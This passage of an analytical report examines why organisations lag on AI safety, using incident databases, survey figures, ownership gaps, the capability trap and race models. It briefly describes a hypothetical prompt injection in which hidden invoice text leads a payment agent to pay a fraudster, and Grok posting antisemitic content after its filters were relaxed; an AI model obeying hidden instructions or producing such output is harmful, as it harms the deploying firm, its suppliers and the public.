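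A single entry can also cover a great deal of harm. In March 2025, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke about scammers who had used fake videos of him to convince fans that they were in a relationship with him. Some of the fans sent money. A database may count the whole campaign as one incident, just as it may count a chatbot's false statement about one person. The number of recorded incidents can therefore fall while the total harm rises.

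The databases' most serious limitation for explaining safety budgets is that they mix failures by companies with crimes by outsiders. Of the three examples from 2025 that Stanford HAI describes in detail, two are frauds: the Jin Dong videos, and fake websites that imitated the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics. Joann could not have prevented the fake sites by spending more on the safety of its own AI systems. The third example does involve a company's own safety controls. In July 2025, the AI company xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot Grok, which then produced antisemitic posts on the social network X. Users spread screenshots within hours, and xAI deleted the posts and temporarily suspended the chatbot's text replies.

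Unlike Grok's failure, a payment agent's failure usually isn't public from the start. If the wholesaler's agent pays the wrong supplier, the company may recover the money quietly, without any journalist hearing of it. Incident databases are therefore least complete for failures inside ordinary companies, which are the failures most deployers' safety budgets are meant to prevent.

### Incidents per unit of adoption

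Dividing the number of incidents by AI use should show whether AI is becoming more dangerous or only more common, but the answer depends almost entirely on how one measures use. The table divides the 55% rise in incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database by each of three adoption figures from earlier in this report, two from McKinsey's global survey and KPMG's figure for agents.

| Measure of adoption | Change in adoption | Change in incidents per unit |
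|---|---|---|
| Organisations using AI (78% to 88%) | +13% | +38% |
| Organisations using generative AI (71% to 79%) | +11% | +40% |
| Organisations deploying agents (12% to 54%) | +350% | −65% |

On the first two measures, incidents per unit of adoption rose by well over a third, but on the last they fell by about two thirds. KPMG's figures run into early 2026, which makes the fall look somewhat larger, but correcting the dates would not remove the disagreement.

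None of these measures is suitable for calculating an incident rate. They count a company once however heavily it uses AI, and they leave out private individuals' use of chatbots and criminals' use of video generators, both of which cause some of the incidents. A useful rate would divide failures by the number of tasks done by the same kind of system, for example wrong payments per million payments. Deployers and developers could calculate this from their own logs, and it would also account for the tasks completed without failure, which a list of failures leaves out.

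### What firms report about their own incidents

Surveys of firms can capture failures that journalists never noticed. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the share was the same in 2025. The survey used the OECD's definition, which covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A chatbot's mistake doesn't count if an employee catches it before anyone acts on it. Firms also can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

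The stable 8% contrasts with the 55% rise in the AI Incident Database. If the 8% had risen at the same rate, it would now be more than 12%. With samples of this size, chance could hide a change of about three percentage points, but not one that large. Both measures can still be right, because the database includes scams and consumer chatbots, and a firm with five incidents counts only once in the 8%.

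Among organisations that had incidents, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share rating their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. AI News (2026) presented these figures as evidence that organisations are struggling to keep up. McKinsey similarly concluded that response capabilities are failing to keep pace with more complex systems.

Both conclusions rest on very few firms. Stanford HAI's charts don't give the number of respondents who had incidents, but the rounded percentages fit 64 firms in 2024 and 38 in 2025. The 2025 figure agrees with the size of the survey, since 38 is 7.6% of 500. The table shows the counts that these totals imply.

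| Firm's rating of its own response | 2024 (64 firms) | 2025 (38 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 18 (28%) | 7 (18%) |
| Good | 25 (39%) | 9 (24%) |
| Satisfactory | 12 (19%) | 12 (32%) |
| Needs improvement | 8 (13%) | 8 (21%) |
| Insufficient | 1 (2%) | 2 (5%) |

If these counts are right, the 10-point fall in "excellent" ratings could easily be due to chance. With so few firms, the two years could differ by about 17 points in either direction without any real change. The rise in the percentage of firms with three to five incidents is at the edge of what chance would produce. The inferred number of such firms was 19 in both years, and the percentage rose because fewer firms in the second sample reported one or two incidents.

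The share of firms that rated their response good or excellent fell from 67% to 42%, and chance is a less likely explanation for this fall. A drop that large would happen by luck only once or twice in a hundred such comparisons. But trying several ways of grouping the answers makes it more likely that one will look significant, so this is moderate evidence. McKinsey's grouping makes the results look worse, because its figure of almost 60% with "satisfactory or negative" views includes the 12 firms that called their response satisfactory.

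Even a real fall in the ratings wouldn't prove that firms had become worse at handling incidents. The incidents may have been harder, or firms with better governance may have started judging themselves more strictly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could survey firms on how long they took to detect an incident, how long they took to stop it and how much it cost.

The same survey shows how easily firms can take a low number of incidents as evidence that their policies work. In 2025, 25% of respondents said that their responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. The 25% figure is three times the share that had any incident in either year. Some respondents may have counted minor errors that fall outside the OECD's definition, or may have had more incidents before 2024. But many of these firms probably had too few serious incidents to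 know whether their policies had made a difference.

### Whether firms act on the failures they can see

If firms neglect AI risks because they don't see them, mitigation should grow most for failures that staff and customers encounter every day. The survey results partly fit this. Mitigation rose by 16 percentage points for inaccuracy, which chatbot users are likely to notice, and fell by seven points for fairness. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool sees only one decision, and the employer won't find the pattern without comparing results across groups.

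Daily visibility explains the changes for other risks less well. Mitigation of cybersecurity risks had the second-largest rise, at eight points, although a break-in can go unnoticed for months. Users can see immediately that a system gives no reason for its answer, yet mitigation of explainability risks fell by three points.

Cost could explain the difference between inaccuracy and fairness equally well. A firm can reduce inaccuracy by having employees check answers or by testing the system on questions with known answers. To check for bias, it may need sensitive data on applicants, a definition of fairness that suits the case, and legal advice. Firms already have security teams and products that they can extend to AI, which could explain the rise for cybersecurity. Who bears the losses also remains a possible explanation, since applicants, rather than the firm, suffer most of the harm from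 a biased hiring tool.

Researchers could test whether firms leave a risk uncorrected because they don't see it or because correcting it costs too much. They would randomly divide firms that use the same hiring tool into three groups. They would give the first group a report on how often the tool rejects equally qualified applicants from different backgrounds. They would offer the second a free correction without saying how large the problem was, and the third would get neither. If firms hadn't seen the risk, the report should lead them to pay for a correction. If the correction had been too expensive, the free offer should have the larger effect. If firms read the report and still refused a cheap correction, that would be evidence that they neglect the risk because the losses fall on people outside the firm.

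A single company could run a simpler comparison. Suppose it uses one model both to answer employees' questions and to sort invoices overnight. Suppose also that errors in the two tasks are equally expensive, and that the same kind of test would find them at about the same cost. If the company tests only the answers, it is probably because employees see them.

Failure to notice risks can't fully explain the mitigation gap, because a firm that calls a risk relevant has already noticed it, though it may underestimate its size. In 2025, 56% of respondents did not call autonomous or unintended actions by AI a relevant risk. Some of them may have missed a real danger, while others had no AI agents in use. But at least 15% of respondents called the risk relevant and were not mitigating it. Their delay must have another cause, such as having nobody in charge of the problem or nobody who knows how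 to fix it.

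## Unclear ownership and missing skills inside the organisation

A firm may recognise an AI risk and still fail to address it because everyone who could act expects someone else to, or because the firm lacks the people, methods or time.

### How a harm passes from one party to the next

Suppose the wholesaler rents its payment agent from a software vendor, which built the agent on a frontier developer's model. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster $60,000. Four parties could have prevented the fraud, and each had some reason to leave that to another.

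| Party | What it could have done | Why it might leave this to others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents | It doesn't know which customers will connect the model to payments |
| Software vendor | Make the agent ask before it changes bank details | It assumes that the developer tested the model and that the customer will set limits |
| Finance department | Phone suppliers to confirm new details | It bought the agent to save time and assumes that the security team approved it |
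| Security team | Test the agent with fake invoices | Finance chose the product, and nobody broke into the network |

These assumptions can persist because each firm sees little of the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for firms' limited view beyond the companies they deal with directly. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions that a firm adds to a model before anyone uses it. The developer, the vendor and the deployer can each add some, but each sees only its own. If the system starts to treat one group worse than others, none of them can tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or a combination. Such a firm also can't work out how much harm it would prevent by spending more.

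Firms further up the supply chain may not disclose a risk they know about, probably to protect commercial secrets, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). In other cases they don't realise they have created one. The firm that uses the finished system then has to manage risks nobody has told it about, so unclear ownership can cause risks to go unseen.

Responsibility can also be unclear inside a company. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers use AI in their core business. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten described having to trust blindly that other companies were compliant. Some departments saw AI compliance as paperwork that distracted them from their main work and thought another department should handle it. The researchers found participants through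 their own professional networks, so the interviews don't show how common these problems are.

Laws can make it harder for firms to leave safety to others. The EU AI Act gives duties to several parties along the supply chain, and a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also makes manufacturers of defective software and components strictly liable. But a rule aimed at only one party can make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialist firms that adapt its product. In one example with three specialists, a weak safety standard for the specialists alone made the product less safe in two of the three domains than having no standard. This can happen if the developer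 does less because it expects the specialists to compensate. Regulating both the developer and the specialists avoided the problem.

Companies' public documents suggest that they may not know which AI risks are theirs to deal with. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared such documents from 200 of the world's largest companies with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks for which experts considered them most responsible than other risks. For example, the experts held deployers especially responsible for harms that arise when several AI agents interact, but only about 1% of the deployers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged these harms.

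Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if their sector was vulnerable to it. Among the 100 largest, each extra point of vulnerability on a five-point scale raised the chance of acknowledgement by about seven percentage points. This fits the externality explanation at least as well as unclear ownership. The result on responsibility is also a weak test, because experts rated deployers as highly responsible for nearly every risk, so the ratings varied little. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it publicly.

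### Who is in charge of AI governance

Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked organisations which business function was primarily responsible for AI governance. The table leaves out customer care, "other" and respondents who didn't know.

| Function | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 21% | 21% |
| Risk and compliance | 13% | 19% |
| AI-specific governance roles | 14% | 17% |
| Data and analytics | 17% | 13% |
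| Engineering | 10% | 8% |
| Legal | 7% | 6% |
| Internal audit or ethics | 4% | 5% |
| No function | 9% | 5% |

Risk and compliance departments gained the most. In its summary, Stanford HAI instead highlights AI-specific governance roles, which it says "grew 17%" in 2025. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) repeats this in *A view from DC* as evidence that the profession is maturing quickly. But 17% is the share of organisations that gave such roles primary responsibility in 2025, up from 14%, not a count of jobs. The survey's first wave covered more than 750 people, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, and the second about 500. With samples of that size, a three-point rise could easily be due to chance. The six-point rise for risk and compliance and the fall in organisations with no owner probably aren't.

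Missing ownership can't explain most of the mitigation gap, because few organisations now lack an owner. At least 15% of respondents called unintended actions by AI a relevant risk and weren't mitigating it, while 5% had no function in charge. At least 10% of organisations therefore had an owner and saw the risk but didn't act. That minimum falls to about 6% if the respondents who didn't know who was in charge also worked for organisations without an owner.

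An organisation can have an owner for AI governance in general without making someone responsible for each system. An information security team may see its job as keeping attackers out, and so give little attention to an agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake. The survey recorded which function was in charge, but not whether a named person had the authority and budget to stop a particular system.

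Frontier developers' published frameworks also leave gaps in who is responsible for AI risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 AI providers on their arrangements for managing risk. Eight received 0% for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored highest on this measure, at 75%, because it has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but it was unclear whether that person makes decisions or challenges other people's. None of the 12 had a central function to coordinate all its work on AI risk. Some providers may have internal roles that their published frameworks don't mention.

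### Whether naming an owner improves safety

McKinsey reports that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, compared with 1.8 for those without. This 0.8-point difference exaggerates the advantage of having an owner. The average for all organisations was 2.3, so if the 5% without an owner averaged 1.8, the rest must also have averaged about 2.3, not 2.6. The higher figure probably covers only those that put AI-specific roles or internal audit and ethics teams in charge, which McKinsey singles out as the highest scorers. The difference between having any owner and having none is then about 0.5 points, and the 1.8 comes from only about 25 organisations.

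Even the smaller difference doesn't show that ownership makes an organisation more mature. Governance is one of the five components of the maturity score, so an organisation may gain points simply for having an owner. A company may also create a dedicated role because its programme has grown large enough to need one. And a rich company can afford both a head of AI governance and good controls, even if neither caused the other.

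Banking provides a better test, because a law forced some banks to appoint people to oversee risk. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the Dodd-Frank Act required publicly traded American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and Haubrich compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, before and after the change. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with similar banks just below it.

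CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises a study that found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk. Across 120 versions of the analysis, risk fell significantly in 3% and rose significantly in 14%. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction.

This result may not carry over to AI safety. The study mainly measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day, and it didn't measure how much the banks spent on controls. Banks also take many risks on purpose because they earn money from them. A wholesaler earns nothing from the risk that its agent pays a fraudster, so someone responsible for that risk would have more reason to reduce it. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found that setting up a committee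 doesn't reduce a bank's risk on average, but they argue that committees can be valuable anyway.

Evidence from cybersecurity is more favourable. Frank's *Board technology expertise and data breaches* found that cybersecurity committees were associated with fewer breaches after allowing for stable differences between firms. However, a firm may set up a committee and buy better security at the same time, perhaps after a breach, and the spending could then explain the fewer breaches. Comparing different firms is even less reliable. A study summarised in Istari's *the impact of cio characteristics on data breaches* found that firms that publicly disclose having a chief information officer are more likely to suffer a breach. The officers are unlikely to be the cause, since large firms are probably both more likely to have one and more attractive to attackers.

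An owner may also not know enough to do the job. *Inexpert Supervision* draws on interviews with 20 company directors and 18 cybersecurity executives and consultants. Directors without expertise held the same meetings and received the same reports as experts, but often asked superficial questions such as "How are we doing?" Some relied on the head of security to teach them how to oversee security, which left the head largely in control of their own supervision. The non-experts generally thought their oversight was adequate, while the experts did not.

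Among 1,000 randomly chosen American companies, fewer than 15% disclosed having a director with cybersecurity expertise, while all disclosed having financial experts. Boards get regular updates from 95% of security chiefs, according to Georgia CEO's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026), but many boards mainly listen. Naming an owner may therefore do little for AI safety unless that person has the skills to judge what they are told.

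### What managers say holds them back

Missing skills are the obstacle managers mention most often. The table shows the main obstacles named in the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, where respondents could choose more than one.

| Obstacle | To responsible AI, 2024 | To responsible AI, 2025 | To scaling agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 51% | 59% | not listed |
| Limited resources or budget | 45% | 48% | 34% |
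| Uncertainty about regulation | 40% | 41% | 38% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% | 38% |
| Resistance in the organisation | 22% | 26% | 23% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% | 9% |

The rises in knowledge gaps and technical limitations are both larger than chance would usually produce, though the second is only slightly larger. The other changes could be due to chance, including the small fall in lack of executive support, which McKinsey describes as an improvement.

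These answers mix three situations. The wholesaler may have nobody who knows how to test an agent with fake invoices, although a specialist could teach an employee in a few weeks. It may have capable staff but find that no available method reliably stops the agent from following hidden instructions. Or it may have turned down a $50,000 quote for supervision. A manager could report these as a knowledge gap, a technical limitation and a budget constraint, respectively, but could also call any of them a knowledge gap.

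Each situation should produce different evidence. Unfilled safety jobs would suggest that a firm lacks the skills it needs. If no method exists, even rich and well-staffed firms will keep having the same failure. If a firm has chosen not to pay for a safeguard, it will add it quickly once a large customer or a regulator insists.

Respondents have reasons to prefer blaming a lack of skills. Many of them run or fund the programmes they describe, so saying that the company chose not to pay would mean criticising their employer or themselves. Citing a knowledge gap blames nobody and can justify a larger training budget. Their answers about money also fit poorly with their answers about executives. Since 48% named limited resources and only 14% named lack of executive support, at least 34% named limited resources but not lack of executive support. Executives usually decide the budget, so many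 respondents must think their executives support responsible AI without fully funding it.

McCormack and colleagues found examples of all three situations. Eight of their 15 participants said they lacked tools for assessing AI, and six said they lacked the time or resources to test for bias and reduce it. But one company knew how to reduce bias. A senior data analyst there said staff offer leaders several versions of a model with different trade-offs between bias and profit, and the leaders choose mainly on profit. McCormack and colleagues also describe research on predicting reoffending in which existing techniques reduced bias significantly with little loss of accuracy.

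*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check them for fairness before use, not because bias is unsolvable. The argument is based on experience auditing AI systems. Auditors see many real failures, but they benefit from the view that more checking would have prevented them.

### How pressure for output uses up the time for prevention

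A firm can also lack skills because it earlier chose not to pay for them. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain how this happens. They used more than a dozen case studies, in industries such as car manufacturing, semiconductors and chemicals, to investigate why companies so often abandon improvement programmes that work.

In their model, output depends on how many hours people work and on how well the process works, which they call its capability. Managers who want more output can press people to work harder, which helps at once, or give them time to improve the process, which helps later. Capability declines without maintenance, but not immediately, so when a team skips it, output rises for a while and nothing seems to go wrong.

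Suppose a team at the wholesaler has 200 hours a week for setting up AI agents, preventing failures and repairing them. Its managers want it to spend 160 of those hours on new work instead of 140.

| Stage | Prevention | Repair | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 20 | 140 |
| Team cuts prevention | 20 | 20 | 160 |
| Failures rise some months later | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| Team cuts prevention again | 0 | 40 | 160 |
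| Failures rise again | 0 | 80 | 120 |

The team meets its target twice, but each time it later loses the hours it gained to repairing the extra failures. It ends up doing less new work than at the start and no prevention. Returning to 40 hours of prevention would cut new work to 80 hours until repairs fell, which is hard to propose to managers already disappointed with 120. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

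The process can also run in the other direction. If prevention reduces repairs and the team spends some of the saved time on more prevention, failures keep falling. In the successful cases, leaders set this time aside for further improvement. A company could do the same with the hours AI saves its staff, or it could use them to meet a higher target.

Managers often misread the effects of pressure. Suppose they press for more output and get the equivalent of six extra hours per person each week, two from shorter breaks and four from skipped training and maintenance. Managers who don't see the skipped work will conclude that pressure produced all six hours, three times its real effect. When output later falls, they are likely to blame the staff and press harder.

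At one company, managers said a new way of developing products had failed because engineers lacked discipline. The engineers said they had no time to take the courses or learn the tools. A survey might have recorded either resistance in the organisation or gaps in training and resources, depending on which group answered it. Staff also hid problems. Engineers at one firm called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's faults would come to light first.

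The evidence for the capability trap comes from case studies and simulations, mostly of factories and product development. Nobody has yet measured it in AI safety work, but the conditions for it seem to be present. Of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed, 13 described a rush to implement AI without properly considering the risks. Where bias testing happened, it was usually informal and depended on one person's interest, so it would probably be among the first tasks dropped when a deadline approached.

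### Whether better ownership and more skill have closed the gap

Between the two survey waves, the share of organisations without a responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and fewer lacked an owner. But of the 13 risks in both waves, mitigation rose for six, fell for six and stayed the same for one. This suggests that unclear ownership is not a main cause of the lag, because if it were, mitigation should have risen for most risks.

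A rough calculation shows how weak the response was. Suppose that organisations without a policy mitigated nothing in 2024, and that each organisation that gained a policy then did as much as the average organisation that already had one. The shares of organisations mitigating each of the 13 risks would have risen by a combined 60 percentage points or so, but they rose by only 14. These assumptions overstate the expected rise, because some organisations without a policy surely mitigated something, and controls may take more than a year to follow a policy. Even so, the small rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms act once they have put someone in charge and written rules.

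If missing skills explain the lag, firms should instead gradually catch up on risks they have faced for years and fall behind again whenever AI gains a new capability. Results from McKinsey's global survey partly fit this pattern, since reported mitigation dropped as generative AI spread in 2023 and had recovered by 2025. The gap is now widest for unintended actions by agents. Complaints about knowledge gaps also became more common as companies moved from chatbots to agents, which require different controls.

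But some old risks haven't followed the pattern. Explainability has been on McKinsey's list since 2019. Two explainability methods, SHAP and LIME, are familiar enough that a participant in McCormack and colleagues' study described using them to explain models to management. Yet in 2025 the gap for explainability was almost as wide as for unintended actions. Mitigation of fairness risks fell, although methods for testing and reducing bias exist. The firms concerned may still lack the skills, but several years should have been enough to train or hire someone if these risks had been a priority.

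Missing skills therefore probably explain more of the delay for new risks, such as those from agents, than for old ones. For old risks, a lack of skill seems more like a result of firms' earlier choices about time and money. In Repenning and Sterman's model, those choices begin when senior managers set an output target. Managers may set it higher when they fear that a rival will move first.

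## Competitive pressure and the price of being careful

A firm that sees a risk, knows how to reduce it and would bear the whole loss may still cut back on safety because a rival might reach the market first. Economists study this with models of races, and a simple one is enough to show how it works.

### A race for one prize

Suppose n developers compete for one prize, such as leadership of the market for AI agents. Each divides its effort between speed, x, and safety, s, so that x + s = 1. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's speed. If it wins, the prize survives with probability s, and otherwise an accident destroys it. With total speed X, developer i can therefore expect to keep this fraction of the prize:

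(xᵢ / X) × (1 − xᵢ)

Moving a little effort from safety to speed makes the developer more likely to win and the prize less likely to survive. At the best choice, the two percentage changes are equal. The first is 1/xᵢ − 1/X per unit of effort, because the developer's own speed also adds to the total. The second is 1/(1 − xᵢ). If all developers are alike, X = nx and the condition becomes

(n − 1)/(nx) = 1/(1 − x)

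The solution is x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1), so the safety share is s = n/(2n − 1). This is an equilibrium, meaning no developer can do better by changing only its own effort.

| Developers | Safety share | Chance that an accident destroys the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 56% | 44% |
| 10 | 53% | 47% |
| Very many | 50% | 50% |

A lone developer wins at any speed, so it can put nearly everything into safety. Adding a second developer lowers the safety share by 33 percentage points, but adding the next three lowers it by only another 11 in total, and adding a sixth lowers it by one point. Researchers who look for a fall in safety spending each time a company enters a crowded market may therefore find none, even if competition matters a great deal.

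The race also leaves the developers worse off. The next table shows the fraction of the prize that one of two developers can expect to keep.

| | Rival puts 90% into safety | Rival puts 67% into safety |
|---|---|---|
| **This developer puts 90% into safety** | 45% | 21% |
| **This developer puts 67% into safety** | 51% | 33% |

The developer gains by choosing 67% whatever the rival does. Both then end up with 33%, although they could have had 45% each. Nobody outside the race loses anything in this model, so the result does not depend on firms ignoring harm to others. The model also explains why a developer might ask for a rule that binds everyone but refuse to follow the same rule alone.

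The safety share depends heavily on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. If the chance of winning is proportional to speed raised to the power r, the safety share for n developers is n/(n + r(n − 1)). For two developers, it is 91% when r is 0.2 and 50% when r is 2, where small leads matter more. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, similarly find that when states race to build a dangerous military technology, the race is usually more dangerous if a small lead brings a larger chance of victory.

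A legal commentary in Lawfare argues that AI is not such a race, because competition has no finish line, rivals quickly copy or reverse-engineer new methods, and AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover in front. If that is right, r is low and developers lose little by being careful. But they may still behave as if r were high if they believe a lead is worth a lot.

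### What richer models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this kind. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. If the AI is unsafe, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, so at an enmity of 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster.

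Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Setting se/µ equal to 1/n gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With µ at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

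| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know nothing about capabilities, safety falls towards zero as the number of teams grows, whereas in the simpler model it never falls below half. The results differ because a small cut in safety can decide a close contest outright in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but only slightly improves a team's odds in the simpler one. Ord likewise argues in *AI races* that companies are unlikely to settle on very low safety, because all of them would prefer other arrangements, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out.

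Lower enmity makes the race safer at every level of information. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to study a commitment by developers to share extreme profits. This commitment makes losing less bad, so developers have less reason to cut corners on safety. It would have to be binding, because a developer about to win would gain the most from breaking it.

Better safety technology helps less if developers use part of the benefit to go faster. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore this possibility, starting from a breakthrough that aligns many AI systems to human values with little loss of performance. In the small model, suppose a breakthrough raises the prize's chance of survival from s to √s. If two developers kept their safety shares at 67%, the chance would rise from 67% to 82%. But each now does better by cutting its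 share to 50%, so the chance rises only to 71%, and they lose nearly three quarters of the possible gain by going faster.

The developers cut back only when a breakthrough makes the last units of safety effort less valuable than before. If the new method instead makes each unit 20% more effective, so that the chance of survival is 1.2s, they keep their shares at 67% and the chance rises to 80%. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough to make AI safe.

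*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may deploy AI too early when being first brings an advantage, particularly if their technologies are similar. They may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost, in which case too few enter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, resources shift from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing to build human-level AI even though they expect that reaching it will do them more harm than good.

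*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers racing from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the developers would take 69 months and the risk would be 4%. If all three were instead required to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, without slowing down, the risk would fall only to 54%.

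Gan divides the extra risk between two causes, the contest for the prize and each developer's disregard for the harm its speed may do to its rivals. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. But Gan infers the strength of the contest instead of measuring it. Without a contest, a developer in the model would accept a month's delay for a small reduction in danger, and at racing speed a month's delay would bring about eleven times that reduction. Gan sets the strength of the contest to account for this gap. If real developers go fast because they think the danger is small, the calculation wrongly attributes their speed to the contest. The risk figures are also a scenario, not an estimate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10%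 to 25%, so even Gan's lower case is at the top of his range.

### How pressure affected safety in older industries

Other industries have much better data, because regulators have recorded injuries, inspections and accidents for decades. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, compared injury rates at American workplaces with their owners' finances. Injury rates rose with a company's debt and after unexpected losses of cash, and fell after unexpected gains. The unexpected changes in cash are stronger evidence than a comparison of rich and poor firms, because a badly managed firm may have both high debts and many accidents. Companies with more injuries were also worth substantially less, so shareholders probably bore some of the cost of the missing precautions.

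Profit targets can have a similar effect even when a company has enough money. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, used workplace records from the US safety regulator to compare companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. About one employee in 24 suffered an injury or illness in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second, a difference of roughly an eighth. Companies in the first group also had heavier workloads and had made unusual cuts to spending that was easy to postpone. The link between narrowly meeting forecasts and injuries was stronger where firms bore less of the cost of injuries because their insurance premiums depended less on their claims.

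Neither study measured competition, and even a monopoly can come under pressure from lenders and investors. The results fit Repenning and Sterman's account of managers who take time away from prevention to meet a target, but competition is only one possible reason for a high target.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined competition between garages using 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Drivers want their cars to pass, so a garage that fails a car may lose the customer. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The law and the test were the same everywhere, so differences in rules can't explain the pattern. Garages may cluster where cars are newer and cleaner, which could also raise pass rates, but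 that wouldn't explain why customers left after a failed test.

The emissions case resembles AI testing more closely than AI development. If a developer can choose among outside evaluators, each evaluator may worry that a harsh report will send the developer elsewhere. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports concern about close ties between the industry and some of its evaluators. A regulator could remove the pressure to be lenient by assigning evaluators to developers at random.

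Studies of airlines give reason not to assume that competition always erodes safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, with a clearer link among the smaller ones. *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (Golbe, 1986) found no significant relationship. The two results may not conflict, because serious accidents are so rare that a study of a few dozen airlines can easily miss a moderate effect.

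The larger test came in 1978, when the United States let airlines set their own fares and routes. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1992) reports that accident rates kept falling even though competition increased sharply. Better aircraft and air traffic control could have hidden some harm from competition, but there was no sign of a collapse in safety. The government still regulated maintenance and pilot training, so airlines could not legally compete by going below those standards. A crash also destroys the airline's own aircraft and is widely reported. Most of these conditions do not apply to organisations that deploy AI agents.

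*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) asked participants in a race to choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and brought faster progress, but made a setback more likely if the participant won or tied. The setback affected only that participant, so externalities can't explain the unsafe choices. The study linked those choices to falling behind. If companies behave in the same way, the developers in second and third place may be more tempted to cut safety than the leader. But companies may behave differently, because participants risked only a small payment and didn't have to answer to a board, regulator or court.

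### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

In 2023 and 2024, leading developers began publishing frameworks that set danger thresholds for their models and described what they would do if a model reached one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached such a threshold. Some cited what competitors might do. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' grades involve judgement, but anyone can check whether a written pledge has changed.

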